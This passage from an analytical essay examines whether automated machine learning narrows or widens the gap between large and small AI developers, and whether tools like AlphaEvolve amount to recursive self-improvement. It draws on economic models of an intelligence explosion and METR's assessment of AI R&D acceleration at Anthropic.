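The lag is longer on private benchmarks, so the public ones may understate it. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it much more useful. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate for work that doesn't resemble a well-known test. Even a lag of eight to ten months would rarely matter to a shop that wants to sort its emails.

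The size of these models is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At half a byte per parameter, which is already heavily compressed, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 18 of them:

18 × $3.92 × 8,760 hours ≈ $620,000 a year

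Most small firms couldn't afford this, but they can pay to use the model by the token. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that rate, the model can read 1,000 emails of 500 tokens each for $1. Because the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model, which limits what Moonshot can charge.

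Closed models are becoming cheaper too. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

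The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Benchmark questions are easier to price than finished work, which may need several attempts and someone to check the result. One reader replied to Roodman and Bye that AI companies are selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the decline.

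These falling prices do not necessarily help open-weight developers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies are also cutting the price of each level of performance. In Seger and colleagues' terms, cheap closed models widen the use of AI, but the same few companies still develop them.

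Cheaper models also do little to reduce the cost of experiments. In *Athanor*, the agents' language models accounted for about $1,060 of the $11,800 total. If their cost fell 13-fold, the total would drop by only 8%, to about $10,800. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of computing falls about six times more slowly than the price of AI.

The evidence suggests that automation narrows the gap in adapting existing models. A small firm can start from a model nearly as good as the best public one, at a price that keeps falling. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive tasks, which would suit many small firms. A small firm still has to judge whether the adapted model works.

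### Training a specialised model

Some tasks need a model trained on the company's own data, such as a forecast of which customers will leave. When that data is in clean tables, free tools have removed most of the advantage large companies used to get from their specialists. Coding agents are beginning to do the same for more complicated models. Tian and colleagues had agents try to improve a published recommender system. Each 12-hour attempt would have cost about $47 on an H100 GPU, about the same as half an hour of an expert's time.

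More computation does not always help. Like Meta's agent, the agent running on GPT-6 Astra in *RSI Arena* stopped improving early. It chose its final model after 43 hours and, although it kept training, didn't replace it in the remaining four days. A small firm that can pay for only the first part of a search may therefore give up less performance than its budget suggests.

Data is harder to replace. Meta trained its search model on hundreds of millions of examples from its own users, which a start-up can't rent. The large companies' advantage in recommenders therefore comes from their users as much as from their processors. That advantage is weaker in fields where they have no special access to data. A hospital or a factory may have records that Google and Meta lack, and an agent could help its staff use them.

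Contracts can also restrict what a firm builds. OpenAI's business terms from 2023 prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. The terms made exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer kept those models for its own use. Under these terms, a shop could use a language model to label complaints and then train a small classifier on the labels for its own use, but a start-up could not train a rival chatbot on the same model's answers. Anthropic's commercial terms have also barred customers from using its services to train competing models.

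These bans are hard to enforce, because short answers from different models look much alike. They still matter to a company that wants investors or large customers, who are likely to ask where its training data came from. The bans mostly protect the companies that sell language models, so they do little to stop other firms from building specialised models.

### Training a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. At the November 2026 median price, that would cost about $121 million, or 86 times as much as the search campaign. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million hours on a similar processor to train DeepSeek V3, which would cost about $11 million at the same price.

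DeepSeek's figure shows that a skilled team can use far less computation than Meta did. But the figure covers only the final training, not the experiments from which DeepSeek learned how to use so little. Agents mostly automate such experiments, so this is the part of the work where a company with many processors would gain most.

Both models are also old. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. Very few organisations could finance even a fraction of that.

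In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed analysed about 171,000 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence in AI research after deep learning took off in 2012, while lower-ranked universities had lost ground. They blamed unequal access to computing power, which they called the compute divide. Paper counts are only an indirect measure of this divide, because the firms were also hiring researchers and had more data.

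*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why a few companies might come to dominate the market for foundation models. A developer has to train a model before selling anything, but can then serve many customers with it. A training cost of $1 billion works out to $10 per customer for a developer with 100 million customers, but $1,000 per customer for one with a million. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but thought these economies of scale could produce more concentration later. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that other developers can still compete, although neither Moonshot nor Amazon is a small outsider.

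Automation could also strengthen the leaders because they can use models that nobody else has. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, then an open-weight model that is three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the developer's own researchers. The extra delay matters little to someone adapting a model, but a great deal if the developer is using the unreleased model to build the next one.

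Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training continuously on users' feedback. The developer of an open-weight model gets no feedback from people who download it and run it privately. An earlier Interconnects article describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

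Automation probably widens the gap in frontier training. Agents save engineers' time, but the largest developers could already afford enough engineers. Agents also make better use of processors, which benefits the developers that have the most of them. A new competitor would need a much cheaper way to train, as DeepSeek seemed to have in 2024. Agents might help a competitor find one, but if the method were published, the leaders could copy it and run it on far more processors.

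## Is automated machine learning a form of self-improvement?

A developer that uses its newest model to build the next one gains most if each new model is also better at building models. That would be recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves the systems that do the improving, so that gains feed further gains. Automated machine learning looks like an early form of it, because software is already designing software that learns. Whether it really is one depends on three premises:

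- Ability: AI can do the work of designing AI.
- Feedback: the improved systems are the ones that do the designing.
- Sustained gains: each round of improvement makes the next at least as productive.

The premise about sustained gains matters only if the other two hold. Evidence from companies already supports the ability premise for tasks a computer can score, since agents at YouTube and Meta designed changes good enough to launch. The feedback premise is harder to meet.

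### Good's machine and Drexler's services

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

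In this version, the feedback premise needs no separate argument, because a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. Real systems are narrower, and one that is excellent at recognising photographs may be unable to design anything.

In 2017 headlines described Google's architecture search as an AI that had built its own AI, and some commentators took this as a step towards software that improves itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also cites Zoph and Le's work on architecture search as a sign that the automation of AI research was speeding up, but reaches a different conclusion about where this leads.

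Drexler describes AI research as a collection of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. In his account, specialised tools take over these jobs one by one, and each better tool helps with the rest of the research. Tools and people together produce the improvement, without any single program rewriting itself. Drexler considers this a more direct route to an intelligence explosion than building one agent with every research skill, which would be extra work for no benefit.

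This makes the feedback premise easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. For decades, engineers have designed new chips on computers that contain older chips. By a loose enough standard, the computer industry has been improving itself, even though people have done most of the thinking. A useful standard must therefore consider how large the feedback is and how much of the work AI does.

### A better image classifier is not a better designer

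Google's architecture search doesn't meet the feedback premise, because the networks it designs don't help with the next search. NASNet, for example, labels photographs and can't propose a network layout. The controller, which proposes the layouts, did improve during a search, because training made successful choices more likely. But this was ordinary learning within one search space, and the controller never incorporated any of the networks it designed.

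The controller came closer to self-improvement when it designed a component for recurrent networks. It was itself a recurrent network, so Google could in principle have built the next controller from that component. A better controller would probably have helped little, because random search did only slightly worse than the existing one in NASNet's search space.

Meta's campaign on search suggestions has the same limitation, because it did not change Claude, the designer. The agent could use a record of its earlier successes and failures, which is a modest kind of feedback.

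### Evolving a learning algorithm from basic mathematics

Architecture search also kept the learning method fixed. Every candidate learned by backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the whole learning algorithm instead. The researchers allowed 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying numbers or taking a sine, and deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

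Each candidate was a short program with three parts. Setup chose starting values, Predict turned an example into an answer, and Learn adjusted the stored values after seeing the correct answer. All three parts were empty at first. The search then repeated a simple cycle:

1. Pick ten programs at random from the population and find the one with the best score.
2. Copy it and usually make a random change, such as adding an instruction, deleting one or rewriting a whole part.
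3. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest program.

To score a program, the computer ran Predict and Learn on training examples and then Predict alone on new ones. The tasks were tiny, such as telling two kinds of object apart in heavily compressed images, so one processor core could score at least 2,000 programs a second. At that speed, the main experiment's 10,000 processes could score about 9 trillion programs in five days, compared with the 12,800 networks trained in Zoph and Le's search.

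The search needed this speed because working programs were rare. In a simplified test, only one random program in ten million beat a standard method on data with a straight-line pattern. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its lead grew on harder ones. On data without a straight-line pattern, random search found nothing. These results support the view that random search did well in architecture search mainly because people had prepared the search spaces.

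The best-known result came from tasks that Real and colleagues generated with small neural networks. When a search used one task, the evolved program had the right weights hard-coded. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, hard-coding no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. The researchers had made this result easier to find by restricting the search to operations such a network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program.

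They lifted those restrictions for the main experiment. The best program correctly classified 84.1% of full-size images from two classes, compared with 82.2% for a human-designed two-layer network given the same total computing budget for tuning. It had arrived at several techniques already known to researchers, including adding noise to the input and combining the weights from every training step.

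The search also adapted algorithms to the amount of training data. With only 80 training examples, eight of Real and colleagues' 30 runs evolved a form of noise that can help when data is scarce. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

These algorithms were still far behind the best human designs. The small version of NASNet was right more than 97% of the time when choosing among ten classes, which is a harder task than choosing between two. AutoML-Zero's programs could not express convolution, the main operation in most image networks at the time. They had no loops either, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. People also had to untangle the winning code by hand before they could tune it for new tasks.

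AutoML-Zero is stronger evidence for the ability premise than architecture search, because it automated a more basic part of the work. It doesn't satisfy the feedback premise, because people wrote the cycle of copying and changing programs, and that cycle stays the same however many algorithms it finds. Real and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that researchers in the 1980s had proposed searching for programs that improve themselves and that AutoML-Zero drops this self-improvement requirement. They did start some later searches from an algorithm that evolution had already found, which gave those searches a better starting point but didn't change the method.

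### AlphaEvolve and the model it runs on

Feedback becomes possible when the designer is itself a trained model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent at Google DeepMind that also evolves programs, but uses Gemini to write the changes. The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each version. AlphaEvolve stores the scored versions and prompts Gemini with a selection of them to produce an edit. Gemini's edits are far better informed than random ones, so thousands of attempts can be enough.

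One of the programs AlphaEvolve worked on helps to train Gemini. Much of the training consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. A small program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the grids. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of the grid shapes in Google's records, and the team tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

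The difference between those figures gives a rough idea of how much training time the kernel used. If its share was f, then:

1 − f + f / 1.23 = 0.99, so f ≈ 5%

Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

The saving in labour was larger, though Google's accounts of it differ. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the same work, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

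This counts as self-improvement only if a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve and AlphaEvolve in turn improves Gemini. There is good evidence that a stronger language model helps. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model instead of the usual mixture of models, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding fast ways to multiply matrices. YouTube's agents also did worse with a smaller version of Gemini.

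The effect on Gemini is much weaker. The new kernel shortens training, but Gemini becomes no better at writing code unless Google uses the saved time for something that improves it. An extra 1% of training would probably make very little difference. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months. If each round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. A real round could combine many such improvements, so this calculation shows only how little one kernel contributes.

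AlphaEvolve also contains a faster loop, in which Gemini suggests instructions for AlphaEvolve's prompts and the system evolves them alongside the programs. Results on the matrix problem were worse without this feature. AlphaEvolve improves part of itself this way, but only the instructions, while Gemini's weights stay the same. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of models to do unaided what the current ones can do only with AlphaEvolve's help. That would improve the designer far more directly than a faster kernel does.

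Most of AlphaEvolve's other work does not feed back into the system in this way. The table includes two results from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year.

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result | Possible benefit to AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster | Cheaper training of later Gemini models |
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing power recovered | More computing power for all of Google's work |
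| Attention kernel of an unnamed model | 32% faster | Depends on the model |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | None |
| A large model at the payments company Klarna | Training speed doubled | None |

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers as a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Customers use it as an optimisation tool, supplying code that already works and the measures for judging it (Google Cloud, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*). The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve its routing by 10.4%, but this did not improve AlphaEvolve itself.

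People still contribute a lot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The days of automated search that Google reports can thus follow months of human preparation.

### Chips that help to design chips

AI could also contribute to its own improvement by designing better chips for AI systems to train and run on. AlphaEvolve made a small first contribution to chip design by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. Novikov and colleagues concede that standard design software, used later in the process, independently found the same improvement.

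By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind's review quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the new chip. The review gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the circuit helped or whether it was the one from 2025.

Google's work on chip layout is older and more controversial. A layout fixes the position of a chip's components, including large blocks of memory, and a good one keeps the wires short and uncrowded. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could, in under six hours, produce a layout that matched or beat those of human experts. The network placed the memory blocks one at a time and received a reward based on estimated wire length and crowding. Google used its layouts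 in TPUs.

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from what Google had published. In 2023 the group reported that simulated annealing, a much older search method based on random moves, often did better than the rebuilt method. Google's team replied that the test was unfair because the rebuilt network had not first been trained on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Outsiders can't repeat the original comparison because Google's chip designs are secret.

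The dispute is about the ability premise and resembles the earlier dispute about random search. An AI system that produces a good design may still add little if a simpler method would have done as well. Even if Google is right, the feedback is slow and indirect. A faster chip shortens the layout network's training but gives it no new information about layout, and designing a new chip can take years.

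### Chollet's objection and the replies

François Chollet created Keras, a popular free library for building neural networks, and has co-written AutoML software. In his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion misunderstand both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave.

He argued that no problem-solver is truly general. A human brain suits a human life and might not survive for long in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that the environment is now the bottleneck on human intelligence and that much of that intelligence is stored in civilisation. A cleverer AI would depend on its surroundings in the same way.

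Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, answered nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In the actual world, some methods work in far more situations than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias of any coin from M heads and N tails:

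chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule does slightly worse at first but soon catches up, and it also works on other coins.

The difference between narrow and general methods matters for the feedback premise because a system that can do more kinds of work is more likely to do some that improves itself. Zoph and Le's controller, like the 73% rule, could do only the job its builders had set. Gemini can write an image network, a kernel or a circuit, and some of those jobs affect its own training.

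Yudkowsky also pointed to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor had started from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself and within three days played far better than humans. A system can therefore surpass knowledge that people took centuries to build. But Go is unusually easy to score because it has exact rules and a clear winner. Yudkowsky also did not regard the program as an AI that redesigns itself.

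The two also disagreed about whether intelligence belongs to individuals. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little practical difference whether one agent or a hundred do the work, as long as together they pursue a coherent goal. Drexler thinks it makes a large difference to safety, because people can test separate tools, compare them and use one to check another.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks fits the evidence better than his argument about intelligence. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a good example, since a 23% gain in one part of training produced only a 1% gain overall.

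One reply is that AI can work on the next bottleneck too. Drexler argues that if AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can eventually automate all of AI research. AlphaEvolve has already worked on kernels, data centres and circuits. But Novikov and colleagues say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic score, and experts have needed months to work out what to score. Until AI can do that work too, the people who define the problems will probably remain a bottleneck.

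### Putting the old version back

A thought experiment can test a claim of self-improving AI. If the developer restored the old version of the improved product, would the AI that designed the new version do worse at its next design job?

| Case | What the developer puts back | Effect on the designer's next job |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | An older image network | None |
| AutoML-Zero | A learning algorithm designed by people | None on the search method |
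| Meta's search suggestions | The old ranking model | None on Claude |
| AlphaEvolve's prompts | The original instructions | Worse results |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | The engineers' rule for tile sizes | Later Gemini models take about 1% longer to train |
| Google's chip layouts | Layouts from another method | Slower computing if Google is right, perhaps no change if its critics are |

If the designer would do worse, the size of the effect matters, and so does what people or ordinary software would have achieved anyway. AlphaEvolve's 2025 circuit change fails on the second point because the design software found the same improvement.

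Google could carry out the thought experiment by training two small versions of Gemini on the same budget, one with AlphaEvolve's discoveries and one without, and then running AlphaEvolve with each. The difference in results on new design problems would measure how much AlphaEvolve had improved itself.

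## Could automated AI research keep accelerating itself?

Even if a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at improving Gemini, the cycle could still slow down and stop. Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, so each round may add less than the one before. Whether each gain leads to an equal or larger one depends on whether the better AI can do as much extra research as the next improvement requires.

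### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Economists describe this with a model of innovation from 1995. Write S for the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and R for research effort. Then:

growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ sets how much faster software improves when research effort rises, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good can supply about twice as much research from the same processors. R then rises in step with S, which gives:

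growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, three values of λ give very different futures:

| λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months | 5.8 years |
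| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 22.4 months | 30 years |

At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and at λ = 0.7 it takes about 23% more. In the top row, the model reaches an infinite level of software in less than eight years, so it has to stop applying at some point. It is more useful for judging whether progress speeds up or slows down than for predicting where it ends.

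Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's intelligence explosion is not guaranteed. If λ is below β, progress slows down even when AI does all of the research.

Several teams have tried to estimate the ratio λ/β, usually called r, from records of past software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

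Other interpretations of the evidence are more guarded. Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that r could exceed 1, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call the evidence imperfect and mixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two works are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues cite both earlier studies as evidence that software progress does not accelerate by itself with a constant number of human researchers. Any lasting acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research.

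All of these estimates use data from years when computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the researchers contributed less than estimated, and the estimates of r are too high.

### Unlimited researchers, fixed processors

Researchers need processors to find out which of their ideas work. AI labour can grow with the software, but a better algorithm doesn't put more processors in the data centre. A simple formula shows what could happen if research needs both labour (L) and compute for experiments (K):

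R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

Both start at 1, so R starts at 1. If compute stays fixed while AI labour becomes unlimited, the first fraction shrinks to nothing and R rises only to 2. The result depends heavily on the formula, as two others show:

| AI labour, with compute fixed at 1 | R if each input limits the other | R = √(L × K) | R if labour can replace compute, 0.5L + 0.5K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
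| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The columns differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can use more of one input to make up for less of the other. Clever thinking can stand in for experiments when the elasticity is above 1, but not when it is below 1. In the second case, R levels off however many AI researchers there are, and progress could keep accelerating only if discoveries got easier with time, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

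They tried to estimate this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much research compute each company used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A 1% rise in relative wages went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that companies could easily substitute compute for labour.

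But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counted how many experiments near the size of the biggest current models each company could afford. These experiments had become more expensive because models had grown faster than processors had become cheaper. The second estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

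Whitfill and Wu's study had only 27 observations, and its most important column, research compute, was mostly guesswork. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The study is still useful for showing that the disagreement turns on whether researchers can learn what works at full size from small experiments. If they can, limited compute would slow progress much less. Chan and colleagues note that developers already make some extrapolations of this kind, but they consider the evidence mixed and ask for more data from companies.

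AI may also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't decide the result. The paper compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, needing about 43% as much to get equally far. This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

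In the first formula, making each experiment 2.3 times as informative has the same effect as raising K to 2.3, which lifts the ceiling on R from 2 to 4.6. So a compute bottleneck is not necessarily fixed, although eight tasks are a small sample. Efficiency is also unlikely to keep doubling every three months for long, because experiments can only get so small before they can no longer settle the question.

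Training time also limits how quickly AI research could accelerate itself. Training runs for large models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement required a new run of that length, a developer could finish at most four rounds a year, however capable its AI researchers were. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model with further post-training.

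### A loop that seems too weak to sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or processors. They add up two effects of a 1% improvement in software. The first is its effect on later discoveries when the researchers stay the same, which is usually to slow them. The second is that better software makes AI models more capable, so they do more research.

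total effect = direct effect + (software → capability) × (capability → research)

The arrows stand for percentage responses. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without extra inputs. Cunningham and colleagues measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate this way. From engineers' reported speed-ups, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, productivity would rise fourfold at 15% per point and 2.4-fold at 9%.

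That leaves the loop short of the threshold, but they think the return per point has been rising and don't rule out that the loop will cross it soon. The estimate also depends on the engineers' reports, and people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them.

Progress can speed up even when this condition isn't met. If coding agents make every researcher twice as productive and then stop improving, software improves faster for a while, until diminishing returns offset the gain. A company can delay this slowdown by continuing to buy processors. Evidence that AI development has sped up therefore doesn't establish that it will keep speeding up.

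### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has taken the closest outside look at a developer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. They compared its rate of growth since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

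| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same measure with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their previous rate. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

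Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. The public index alone is less conclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), who believes the acceleration is real, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and no lasting change of pace. The models that Anthropic had not released make the case for acceleration much stronger.

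A twofold acceleration is more than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up of the researchers themselves must be far larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

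1. Capability comes from better methods as well as from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
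3. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so by now the figure would have to be higher still, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra thinks superintelligence could follow within a year if the gains compound. But the same calculation also supports the sceptics, because if researchers work ten times as fast and models improve only twice as fast, limited compute and diminishing returns are offsetting most of the extra labour.

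### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's finding that training compute wasn't the cause doesn't account for the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times the labour, but if research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. A company whose researchers get through more ideas has good reason to buy them more processors. Once Tadepalli accounts for the added research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

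The extra compute in this argument is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, because the company's research budget is not public. If AI is the reason for buying the processors, one could also say that AI caused the acceleration. But the distinction between gains from AI and gains from added compute still matters for the premise about sustained gains, because a loop that needs ever more processors can run only as fast as somebody pays for them.

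Another objection, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026, is that OpenAI's progress had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI, in which case the industry didn't speed up twice.

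The earlier break is well supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that it coincided with reasoning models, greater use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Three of Epoch's four measures showed an acceleration. The fourth, which did not, came from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers had not been training models for that kind of task. Nostalgebraist's explanation would also fit METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. The explanation can't be tested against METR's reasons for crediting AI with the progress since then, because those reasons are redacted.

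OpenAI's own data show a sharper change. In November 2026 it published how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of its own code. The models were tested after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

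This speed-up could also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. A company that fixes an old problem, applies a backlog of human ideas and then trains several larger models in a row would produce the same speed-up. The fast stretch so far covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a backlog from a lasting change.

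Two broader capability indexes show no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't capture. METR reviewed its note on this less thoroughly than its usual reports.

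### Agents still struggle to invent a method

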